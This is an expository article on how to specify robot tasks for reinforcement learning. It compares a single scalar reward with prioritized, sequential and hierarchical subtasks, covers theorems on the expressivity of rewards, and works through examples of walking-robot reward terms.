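# Specifying what a robot should do: one scalar reward or ordered subtasks

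## What specifying a robot's task means

A task specification is a statement of what a robot should do, in a form that a learning or planning algorithm can use. A designer can write it as a scalar reward, a single number that the robot receives at every moment and whose total it learns to maximize. The designer can instead break the task into simpler subtasks and put them in order.

A robot arm may have to move its hand to a target quickly without hitting an obstacle in between. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) simulated nearly this task on a Franka Emika Panda, a widely used research arm. The obstacle was a red cube, the target was a green sphere, and each command to the arm had nine dimensions.

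The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the angles and speeds of the joints and the positions of the cube and target. An *action* is a command to the joints. A *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and a *discount factor*. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

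The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. The *return* of a run is the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms use the *Q-function*, the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. An algorithm can use it to compare the arm's current options without simulating every possible future.

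If the designer gives a reward of 10 when the hand reaches the target and sets the discount factor γ to 0.99, arriving on step 50 is worth 10 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 6.1, and arriving on step 80 is worth about 4.5. Arriving earlier therefore gives a higher return, even though the reward has no term for speed. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty for touching the cube.

### Intention, task metric and training reward

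Engineers often confuse the designer's intention, the task metric and the training reward. The intention is what the designer wants, such as for a robot hand to reach its target quickly without hitting anything. The *task metric* is how the designer measures success, for example the share of runs in which the hand arrives within five seconds without contact. The training reward is the number the algorithm maximises. It may include a *shaping term*, such as a small bonus for each centimetre of progress, which is meant to speed up learning and is not part of the goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the field, lists confusing reward, metric and constraint (a non-negotiable requirement) among the most common causes of bad research in the field.

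*RDA* (2026), a paper on automated reward design, expresses the separation as a formula. Let I be the designer's instruction, E the environment, L the learning algorithm and S a score for how well a policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The best reward function R* is the one that maximises S(L(E, R), I). The reward affects the score only through L, so a reward function is good if the policy trained with it scores well. The best reward can therefore change when the learning algorithm changes, even if the instruction stays the same.

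A metric can also fail to match the designer's intention. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, have the designer list objectives, ask why each one matters until only fundamental ones remain, and then find a measurable variable for each. In their driving example, "drive safely" becomes "minimize collisions", which is measured by peak acceleration or jerk. This measure is reasonable but imperfect, since hard braking raises it even when the braking prevents a collision. A force sensor in the arm's wrist has a similar weakness, because it registers a firm grip on the cube as well as a blow against it.

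The errors in turning a metric into a reward are mostly arithmetic. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience write rewards for a small grid world. The agent should spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. In 53% of cases, the submitted reward failed to encode the task in every layout of food and water. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1.0 for being both. These values look sensible state by state, but the best policy under them is to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) at some point judged how good each state was in isolation, whereas the algorithm adds rewards up over time. The study used one toy domain and seven of the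 participants were undergraduates, so the percentages may not generalize well. But the same mistake is easy to make with the arm. If it receives 0.2 per step for being near the target and the run ends on arrival, hovering is worth up to 20 while arriving is worth 10.

### When a reward "expresses" a task

Whether a reward is right depends on what it is meant to achieve. We can compare four policies for the arm. The first goes around the side of the cube and arrives on step 80. The second goes over the top and arrives on step 120. The third stays still. The fourth pushes straight through, touching the cube on step 25 and arriving on step 50. The designer ranks them in that order, from best to worst. With a reward of 10 for arrival and γ = 0.99, the returns for four collision penalties are as follows.

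| Policy | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 5 | Penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the side | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Over the top | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight through | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | −1.7 |
| Agreement with the designer's order | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

The last row gives the number of pairs of policies that the reward and the designer rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proposed this kind of measure, with a correction for ties, in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* so that a designer can see how far off a reward is.

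On the weakest definition, a reward expresses a task if it makes the right policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that whether a reward can express a task then becomes a nearly trivial question, because any deterministic policy that does not change over time is optimal for some reward. One such reward gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action. But to write it, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which is what training was supposed to find.

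On a second reading, the reward must pick out a set of acceptable policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proposes this reading and separates what a task is from how a reward conveys it to a learner. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must share the highest return. In the looser version, their returns can differ as long as each is higher than the return of every unacceptable policy. If the designer accepts both detours, the strict version fails in every column of the table because the longer detour always earns less. The looser version fails at a penalty of 3, where pushing through earns more than going over the top, but holds at 5.

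Abel and colleagues also tested this in a grid world with a goal and a fire, where moves slip sideways 35% of the time. The two policies they named as acceptable were extremely cautious: next to the fire, they steered in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. A learner given the customary reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, found policies close to these but not identical, while a learner given a reward computed from the acceptable set found one of the two. The customary reward treats the fire as less bad than the designers of that set did, which doesn't make it a mistake.

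Under the most demanding reading, the reward must rank all policies correctly, including bad ones. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) builds this reading into its definition of an objective specification as anything that ranks the policies available in an environment. Of the four columns, only the one with a penalty of 10 meets this requirement.

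The order of the worst policies matters, even though nobody intends to deploy them, because training on a real problem rarely reaches the optimum. Skalse and Abate give robotics as an example of a field where finding the globally best policy is typically not feasible, so the reward has to correctly order the mediocre policies that an algorithm will produce. Suppose the arm never discovers either detour, which is quite possible when many joints must move together. A penalty of 5 passed both of the easier tests, but here the arm gets 0 for standing still and 2.2 for pushing through, so training moves it towards the collision. With a penalty of 10, it stands still. And if the arm learns on real hardware, it carries out every intermediate policy, so a wrong order among bad policies matters even when the final policy is good.

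Chance makes the ranking harder to get right. Muslimani and colleagues give a car a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above staying parked, as does any policy with a crash rate below one in six. If a crash were worth −100, the policy that crashes once in ten drives would rank below staying parked. The safe drive is the best outcome under either number, so someone who checked only the optimum would see no difference between the two rewards. The same problem affects the arm. Even with a penalty of 10, a policy that goes round the side but pushes straight through in one run out of ten has an expected return of 3.9, which is more than the slower detour that never touches anything.

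A designer may be able to rank only some policies. A task metric ranks them all by giving each a score, but the ranking is often coarse. For example, the share of clean arrivals is zero both for standing still and for pushing through. Abel and colleagues therefore allow partial orders, in which the designer ranks some policies and leaves the rest open. Some orders cannot be expressed by any scalar reward.

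### Order of importance, order in time, levels of control

The alternative to a single number is a set of ordered subtasks, where "ordered" can have several largely unrelated meanings.

The order can mean importance, so that avoiding the cube ranks above reaching the target and no gain in speed makes up for a collision. This is a *priority order*, also called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. One policy ranks below another if it does worse on the first subtask where their expected returns differ. Comparing the number of collisions first and the return for arrival second puts the four policies in the table in the designer's order, without anyone choosing a penalty.

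Taken literally, the strict order prefers an arm that stands still to one that moves, because a moving arm always has some tiny chance of touching something. Designers therefore usually allow some *slack*, a loss they will tolerate on the higher subtask to leave room for the lower one. In the definition that Rietz and colleagues use, the lower subtask may choose only among policies whose result on the higher subtask is within a fixed distance ε of the best. Someone still has to choose ε, but it sets the tolerated loss rather than a rate of exchange between collisions and seconds. Methods that enforce such orders exist in both classical robot control and reinforcement learning.

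"Ordered" can also mean a sequence in time. To put a peg into a hole, for example, the arm must first pick up the peg. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed writing such tasks as reward machines, small automata that track which stage the robot has reached and change the reward accordingly.

It can also mean levels of control. A planner chooses "go to the left of the cube", and a motor controller below it turns that into joint commands many times a second. Each level can have its own reward. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), a paper on reward functions written by language models, the upper level's reward depends on the state, the last subtask the agent executed and the subtask it now chooses.

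None of these orders determines the others. Avoiding the cube takes priority over reaching, but neither comes first in time, because the arm does both throughout the task. If a designer wrote them as a sequence, first getting clear of the cube and then reaching, the arm would be free to hit the cube in the second stage. Grasping the peg does come before inserting it, but the designer may accept a slightly worse grip if the peg then goes in more reliably. A strict priority for holding the peg would even interfere at the end, when the arm has to let go. The split between planner and controller doesn't determine either order, since both levels could serve one scalar reward, and a single controller without a planner could follow a priority order.

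A real task may need all of them at once. In the peg task, a planner would call the grasp and then the insertion, and in both stages the controller would prioritize avoiding the cube over reaching the next position.

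## What a single reward can express

Most work in reinforcement learning assumes that one number per step can describe any task. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists it as one of three dogmas that have shaped the field.

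If the hypothesis is true, a robot designer who can't find a reward that fits the task should keep looking. Otherwise, some tasks have no such reward and need another kind of specification.

### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) treat a goal as a preference between *histories*, the sequences of observations and actions that make up a run. Because chance affects each run, the preference also has to cover probability distributions over histories. They prove that a reward can represent the goal exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s theory of rational choice.

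Suppose the robot arm can take three routes past the cube. Route A takes 3 seconds and has a 2% risk of collision. Route B takes 4 seconds with a risk of 0.01%, and route C takes 5 seconds with no risk.

*Completeness* requires the designer to be able to compare any two distributions, though she may be indifferent between them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a designer who can rank only some policies. Bowling and colleagues mention the view that values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared, and they note that some versions of the theory do without this axiom.

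*Transitivity* rules out circles. If the designer prefers C to B and B to A, she must prefer C to A.

*Independence* requires the designer to prefer X to Y exactly when she prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for every Z and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Here pX + (1−p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. For example, if she prefers route C to route B, she must also prefer a coin toss between C and any third route to a coin toss between B and that third route.

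*Continuity* requires that if the designer ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. So if she ranks the routes C, B, A, she must accept some lottery between the safest and riskiest routes as a fair swap for B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if a utility function u represents it. This function assigns each history a number, and the designer prefers whichever distribution has the higher expected value of u.

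The designer can turn a utility for whole histories into a reward for each step by subtracting the utility before the step from the utility after it. These rewards add up to the right total, so four axioms are enough if the reward can take any form. But a reward defined this way is not always Markov, because it can depend on the whole run so far and not only on the latest step.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, to close this gap. Let t be a single step and let t·X be the distribution X with that step placed in front of it. The axiom requires a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all X and Y,

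u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) × [u(X) − u(Y)].

An earlier step may shrink the difference in utility between two futures, but it must shrink all such differences by the same factor. The original statement uses indifference between two mixtures instead of utilities, and is easiest to read when γ(t) is 1. Suppose the arm is equally likely to have a good run or a bad one, and it must wait one second before one of them. The designer must not care whether the wait comes before the good run or the bad one.

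Given all five axioms, the utility of a history takes the form u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The discount factor γ(t) can vary from step to step, whereas most robot learning uses a fixed one. A factor of 1 throughout gives an undiscounted total, and a factor of 0 marks the end of a task. The designer's preferences determine the factor, so she cannot choose it freely.

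One objection is that psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that stating a goal is different from pursuing it. This seems right for a robot's designer, who can correct an inconsistent specification once she notices it. But it doesn't help when the violation is intentional, as it is in many ordinary robot tasks.

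### Tasks that depend on the past

Abel and colleagues describe an agent in a grid world that should always move in the same direction. The state is the agent's position, and four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. No Markov reward gives all four a higher return than every other policy.

A smaller version of the problem shows why. An agent alternates between two states, whatever it does, and has two actions in each. Its task is to use a different action in each state. Suppose the two actions contribute x₁ and x₂ to the return in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ in the second. The acceptable policies then earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. The reward therefore cannot express this task even on the looser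 reading, which allows acceptable policies to have different returns.

Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. The designer wants action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2. This violates the axiom because the factor γ(t) can weaken a preference about the future, even to indifference, but can't reverse it.

The usual remedy is to add the missing memory to the state. If the state in the grid world includes the agent's last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move expresses the task. But every extra item of memory multiplies the number of states the robot has to learn about.

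*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) keeps the state unchanged and uses two rewards, with a minimum return for each. In the two-state example, action 1 earns (0, 0) and action 2 earns (1, −1). A policy is acceptable if its first return is at least 2 and its second is at least −8. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that uses action 2 in only one of the states has returns of about 5 and −5, which meet both minimums. Never using action 2 gives a first return of 0, and always using it gives a second return of −10, so both of these policies are unacceptable. Miura proves that rewards with minimums can specify any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one does. The proof may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, so for a real robot it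 shows only what is possible in principle.

Abel and colleagues measured how often no reward can express a task. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor sample of the tasks people want done, so these shares are not a reliable estimate of how often robot designers face this problem.

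The method behind the check, a linear program, may be more useful. It runs in polynomial time and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. The arm may therefore need a different reward at each workbench, even for the same task.

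Caution about risk can also require memory. Skalse and Abate consider a designer who prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, even though the second earns more on average. Economists model such caution by applying a curved function to the payoff, so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that a new Markov reward cannot curve the return in this way. If the new return ranks all conceivable runs as the old one did, it must be the old return rescaled and shifted, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more. There may be exceptions in a particular environment where only some runs are possible, but the designer would have to know that environment in detail to exploit them.

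Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a two-step example. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 next. If the designer cares enough about a steady total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it must remember the first number. Here, too, adding that number to the state can fix the problem. Skalse and Abate find another gap in tasks about what the robot could have done, such as always being able to return to its starting point.

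### Strict priorities and the missing break-even point

A strict priority violates continuity instead, and more memory does not help with that. If the arm also had a route D that took 60 seconds with no risk of collision, a designer who puts safety strictly first would rank C above D, because both are safe and C is faster, and D above A.

Continuity requires some mixture of C and A to be exactly as good as D. The designer prefers route C alone to D, but she prefers D to any mixture that includes a chance of taking A, however small, because that chance brings some risk of collision. So no mixture is exactly as good as D, and no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent her preferences, even one that takes the whole history into account.

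The other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms hold. Independence holds because mixing two routes with the same third route shrinks their differences in risk and time by the same factor, so their order stays the same. In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of the theory without continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem and extends it to sequences of events. A preference satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a list of utilities (u₁, …, u_d) represents it, where the designer compares the expected utilities of two distributions in priority order. When continuity also holds, one utility is enough.

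The theorem also describes which changes to the list preserve the preference. The designer can rescale each utility by a positive factor and add any multiple of a higher utility to a lower one. For example, (−risk, −time) and (−risk, −time − 1,000 × risk) give the same order, because the second entry only matters between policies with equal risk. Adding a multiple of time to the first entry would change the order. The designer therefore sets no exchange rate between seconds and collisions.

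Hausner's theorem leaves open how many utilities a task needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition, which they call *Safety First*, under which it needs two. There is one critically unsafe outcome, such as a collision, and any positive probability of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery that avoids it. Continuity still holds among safe outcomes. They prove that a safe outcome then has utility (0, u′), where u′ is a number, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The first entry of an expected utility is therefore minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. If u′ is minus the time taken, route C scores (0, −5), D scores (0, −60) and A scores (−0.02, −2.94), which puts them in the designer's order.

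For tasks with many steps, one method multiplies the ordinary reward for each step by the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. Without this factor, a run that ended in a collision would keep the rewards it had earned before the collision, so the unsafe outcome would no longer have a fixed value.

A limit on risk also violates independence. Suppose the designer asks for the fastest policy with a collision risk of at most 0.01%. She prefers C to A, since A exceeds the limit. Now suppose two policies each take route D in 999 of every 1,000 runs, and in the remaining run one takes C and the other takes A. Both stay within the limit, and the one that includes A is faster by 0.002 seconds on average, so she prefers it. Mixing both options with D has reversed her preference. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with their own small example.

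Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if a problem is finite and discounts later utilities, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state under a strict priority, as it is under a single reward. With a limit on risk, the best policy may have to act at random and may depend on the starting state. They concede that strict priorities suit only tasks whose objectives cannot be traded off, and that such tasks may be less common in practice.

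### What a large weight can and cannot do

Many designers would give collisions a very large penalty. Skalse and Abate's main theorem shows the limits of this approach. Take several rewards R₁, …, R_k and any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns under these rewards, such as strict priority or ranking by the worst return alone. If a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as the rule, then so does some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k. A designer who has shown that no weights work therefore knows that no other Markov reward will work either, at least as long as the states, actions and discount factor stay the same.

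The proof represents each policy as a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later occasions weighted less. The expected return is a linear function of this list, because it is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward. The rule compares policies only by their k returns, so two policies with the same k returns must tie, and the single reward must also give them equal returns. A linear function that gives equal values whenever k other linear functions do must be a weighted sum of those functions, possibly with a constant added.

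Skalse and Abate use this to show that no single reward can reproduce a strict priority between two rewards, except in degenerate cases, such as when the two rewards already rank all policies the same way. Similar results hold for ranking policies by their worst return, by the number of targets they reach, or by one return while requiring a minimum for another.

The arm's routes illustrate the result. Suppose the reward for a run is −w × risk − time, where w is the weight on collisions. Route C has a higher reward than A if 0.02w > 2, which requires w > 100, and a higher reward than B if 0.0001w > 1, which requires w > 10,000. A policy M that takes route A once in 1,000 runs and C otherwise has a risk of 0.002% and an average time of 4.998 seconds. The table lists the policies in the order preferred by a designer who puts safety strictly first.

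| Policy | Risk | Time (s) | w = 1,000 | w = 20,000 | w = 1 million | w = 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| D | 0 | 60 | −60 | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| M | 0.002% | 4.998 | −5.02 | −5.4 | −25 | −65 |
| B | 0.01% | 4 | −4.1 | −6 | −104 | −304 |
| A | 2% | 3 | −23 | −403 | −20,003 | −60,003 |

At a weight of 1,000, B wrongly ranks first. At 20,000, C ranks first, but D ranks fourth instead of second. For D to rank above M, 0.00002w must exceed 55.002, so w must exceed about 2.75 million. The weight in the last column meets this condition and puts all five policies in the right order.

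However, M is only one of many such policies. If the arm takes route A with probability q and C otherwise, D ranks above this policy only when w exceeds 2,750/q + 100. If the arm takes A in one run in 10,000, w must exceed about 27.5 million. This threshold grows without limit as q shrinks, so for any weight the designer chooses, some policy with a small enough chance of taking A ranks above D. Every weighted sum that ranks C above D and D above A creates a break-even point between D and the mixtures of C and A, which a strict priority does not have.

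Once w exceeds 10,000, route C beats every other route and stays optimal, because mixing in another route can only lower the return. The same reasoning applies to any finite problem with a known model. Such a problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and one of them is optimal under the strict priority. The designer can divide the largest possible saving in time by the smallest difference in risk between that policy and a riskier one. Any weight above the result makes the policy optimal. Operations researchers call such numbers equivalent weights, and *Equivalent weights for lexicographic multi-objective programs* (Sherali, 1982) covers how to characterise and compute them.

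Choosing the weight for a robot is difficult because it depends on the smallest difference in risk between routes, which hardly anyone knows in advance. Suppose another 4-second route has a collision risk of one in a million. The weight would then have to exceed 1 million to rule it out. If the designer had chosen 20,000, the arm would take this route.

When the robot can vary its path continuously, there may be no smallest difference. Say the arm can save s seconds on route C by passing a little closer to the cube, at a collision risk of s². The best saving under the weighted sum is then 1/(2w) seconds, which is never zero, so the arm always accepts some risk. Shakerinava and colleagues sketch a similar case, in which minimising length plus a risk penalty produces a path through an unsafe region, while the strict priority produces a path around it. With w at 10,000, though, the arm on route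 C accepts a collision risk of one in 400 million, which few designers would mind.

The designer may also not want the strict order. It ranks a 60-second route above one that takes 5 seconds and leads to a collision once in 50,000 runs. A designer who finds this absurd is willing to accept some risk of collision to save time, and a weighted sum specifies that preference more accurately. If the designer does want the strict order, the errors lower down the ranking can still mislead training, because policies in training usually act partly at random and so resemble M more than C. Researchers disagree about whether priority problems can still be converted into a single reward for training.

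### The dispute over whether reward is enough

A separate claim about reward concerns intelligence in general. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, note that researchers usually explain each ability by a goal of its own. For language the goals might be parsing and sentiment analysis, and for perception the segmentation of a scene into objects. They propose that one general goal could account for all of these abilities. Their argument has four steps:

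1. We can describe an intelligent agent as maximising a single reward in its environment. A squirrel maximises food, and a kitchen robot maximises cleanliness.
2. In a rich environment, an agent can do this well only if it has many abilities, including perception, knowledge and social intelligence.
3. These abilities therefore arise in the service of the reward, and nobody has to specify a goal for each.
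4. Agents can learn to maximise reward by trial and error.

They conclude that powerful reinforcement learning agents could be a solution to artificial general intelligence.

Critics have called the first three steps empty. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) describes the claim as so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that its proponents keep asserting, without specific evidence, that observed behaviour is consistent with reward maximisation. The objection has some force, because any fixed deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. If the reward can be anything, calling a squirrel a reward maximiser rules out almost no behaviour. The second step does make a real claim when the reward is simple and fixed in advance, as food is. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) rejects even that claim and argues that reward maximisation does not explain knowledge,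 learning, language or evolution.

Sutton, a co-author of the paper, has defended a version close to a definition. In a 2021 discussion published by AIhub, he accepted as "not unfair" the summary that an agent maximising reward in a general enough setting would become generally intelligent. He described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, a definition that goes back to the computer scientist John McCarthy. If all goals are rewards, which is the reward hypothesis, then an agent that maximises any reward well is intelligent by this definition. Bowling and colleagues point out that the definition and the hypothesis together would make solving reinforcement learning sufficient for building AI. But the argument then depends on the reward hypothesis, and therefore on the five axioms.

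In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) accept that agents maximise reward but dispute that the reward can be a single number. They argue that animals and useful machines have several conflicting objectives, and that a single number cannot represent every reasonable way of balancing them. They conclude that a theory of intelligence needs rewards with several components. Skalse and Abate note that the paper supports this with qualitative arguments and biological evidence rather than theorems.

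The first premise is hard to deny but settles little by itself. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer's trade-offs satisfy the axioms, one number can represent them, however many objectives there are. The second premise is stronger, and Skalse and Abate later proved a version of it. Their theorem is about ranking all policies correctly, whereas Silver and colleagues need only some single reward whose pursuit brings out the abilities they list. A squirrel that maximised only food might become very capable, even if no single reward could express a strict priority of safety over food.

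Vamplew and colleagues also object to a single reward on safety grounds. Even if it can produce intelligent behaviour in some cases, they consider it an unsuitable basis for general AI, because an agent that maximises one number may behave unsafely or unethically whenever that raises the total. A reward with several components at least measures harm separately, so a gain elsewhere does not automatically cancel it. But someone still has to choose the rule that compares the components. A weighted sum would again let gains cancel harm, and under a strict priority, a badly measured first objective overrides everything below it. For example, if the arm puts avoiding collisions strictly first and its wrist sensor registers a firm grip as a collision, it will not grasp anything.

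## How engineers build a robot's reward

Engineers who train walking robots usually write the reward as a weighted sum of terms. One or two terms describe the task, and the rest keep the motion within the limits of real motors and floors.

### The terms of a walking reward

*Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) gives an example of a reward for four-legged robots that follow a velocity command. The table shows its main terms, where v is the body's velocity, q the joint angles, q₀ the default posture and τ the motor torques. One dot marks a speed, two dots mark an acceleration, and an asterisk marks a commanded value. ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared entries of x. The last two columns show each term worked out for an invented moment in the walk of a robot with twelve joints.

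| Term | Reward at each step | Example | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | 3 × (1 − tanh(4‖v* − v‖²)) | 0.3 m/s off the command | 1.96 |
| Posture | −0.2 × ‖q − q₀‖² | each joint 0.2 rad from default | −0.10 |
| Joint speed | −3 × 10⁻⁴ × ‖q̇‖² | 5 rad/s in each joint | −0.09 |
| Joint acceleration | −2 × 10⁻⁷ × ‖q̈‖² | 200 rad/s² in each joint | −0.10 |
| Torque | −3.5 × 10⁻⁵ × ‖τ‖² | 15 Nm in each joint | −0.09 |
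| Change of command | −0.1 × ‖q*ₜ − q*ₜ₋₁‖² | 0.1 rad in each joint | −0.01 |
| Jerky command | −0.05 × ‖q*ₜ − 2q*ₜ₋₁ + q*ₜ₋₂‖² | 0.1 rad in each joint | −0.01 |
| Foot slip | −0.15 × speed of each foot on the ground | one foot sliding at 0.5 m/s | −0.08 |

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the first term equals 3 when the robot moves at exactly the commanded speed and almost 0 once the error reaches 1 m/s. The jerky-command term is zero while the command changes at a steady rate and grows when the change speeds up or reverses.

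The weights on posture and acceleration differ by a factor of a million, but the two penalties are almost equal because accelerations are numerically much larger than posture errors. A reader therefore can't tell from the weights alone which terms matter.

The sum also sets trade-offs that nobody chose directly. Halving all the torques in the example raises the reward by 0.07. That gain would offset a speed error of up to 0.08 m/s if the robot were walking at exactly the commanded speed, but only another 0.01 m/s of error if it were already 0.3 m/s off.

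Most of the penalties have a practical purpose. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) penalizes joint speed and acceleration to avoid vibrations, and torque to save energy. The weights often depend on the robot. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) weights forward speed twice as heavily as turning for three small quadrupeds, but for the Unitree G1, a humanoid, it weights turning twice as heavily. The G1's reward also includes a penalty of 200 for ending a run early.

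The terms in the table do not determine when each foot should land. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) adds two terms that do, using a schedule C that equals 1 when a foot should be on the ground and 0 when it should be in the air. When the foot should be in the air, the term (1 − C) × exp(−‖f‖²/σ) equals 1 if the contact force f is zero and falls towards 0 as the force grows. When the foot should be on the ground, C × exp(−‖v‖²/σ) does the same for the foot's velocity v, so it is highest when the foot does not slide. The paper's table gives both terms a weight of −0.08, which would penalise a correct gait, so the minus signs are probably a mistake.

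Gait terms must also suit the task. In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), the reward favours a symmetric trot when the robot walks on four legs and a bouncing gait with a fixed 0.4-second cycle when it walks on three. Margolis and Agrawal found that rewarding a fixed distance between the left and right feet would penalise fast turns, in which the feet have to move sideways relative to each other, so they used a target that changes with the body's speed.

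With so many penalties, falling over can become the best policy. If the terms add up to −0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, walking forever gives a return of −50, whereas a fall that ends the run immediately gives about 0. Margolis and Agrawal prevent this by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks as penalties grow, instead of adding the penalties to it. Their total is r_task × exp(0.02 × r_aux), where r_task is the sum of the task terms and r_aux is the sum of the other terms, which is negative. The exponential lies between 0 and 1, so penalties can shrink the reward but cannot make it negative. Because the total is no longer a weighted sum, the same excess torque reduces the reward more when the robot tracks its command well.

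Engineers accept this complexity because simulation differs from hardware. The task of walking on flat ground specifies only the body's velocity, so many gaits score equally well in simulation, and Margolis and Agrawal wrote in 2022 that no one had shown that gaits learned from the task reward alone work on real robots. The extra terms select a gait that is more likely to work outside simulation, but one gait rarely suits every environment. Margolis and Agrawal's robot needed quick steps to sprint on slippery ground and slow, high steps to climb stairs, so they let an operator change eight properties of the gait, including step frequency and foot height, without retraining.

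### Sparse and dense rewards

A designer could avoid most of these reward terms by rewarding only success. A *sparse* reward is zero at almost every step. For example, a robot arm might receive a reward of 10 only when it reaches its target. A *dense* reward gives information at most steps. A sparse reward is usually closer to the task metric but harder to learn from.

A learning algorithm improves a policy by comparing actions that led to higher returns with actions that led to lower ones. Suppose the arm reaches the target only if it makes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A policy that chooses at random would succeed about once in a million runs. Until the first success, every run returns 0, so the algorithm has nothing to compare. Even that success does not show which of the 20 choices mattered.

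A dense formula can have the same problem in places. Cutting the speed error from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s raises the table's first term by 0.59, but cutting it from 1.0 to 0.9 m/s adds only 0.007. A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 m/s therefore gets almost no guidance. One remedy is to start training with low commanded speeds and raise them gradually.

A sparse reward hurts training more on some tasks than on others. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) took three simulated robots from a standard collection, removed one hand-made design choice at a time, and scored the trained policies on the original task without any such help. With a sparse reward, the score of a robot hand manipulating an object fell from 38,777 to 0, and that of a four-legged robot fell from −45 to −2,789. A humanoid's score fell less sharply, from 7,554 to 5,237. In *Deriving Rewards for Reinforcement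 Learning from Symbolic Behaviour Descriptions of Bipedal Walking* (2023), a simulated two-legged walker also learned from a sparse reward, but more slowly. It walked furthest when the reward combined a forward-speed term with a term derived from a symbolic description of the gait.

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, other design choices mattered as well as the reward. The hand also scored 0 if a run continued after the object had fallen. The humanoid scored 0 when its policy received the simulator's raw state instead of selected measurements, and 67 when the policy had to command motor torques directly. For all three robots, a search that changed one design choice at a time could get stuck at a combination that wasn't the best. Most attempts to automate these design choices, including those that use language models, focus only on the reward.

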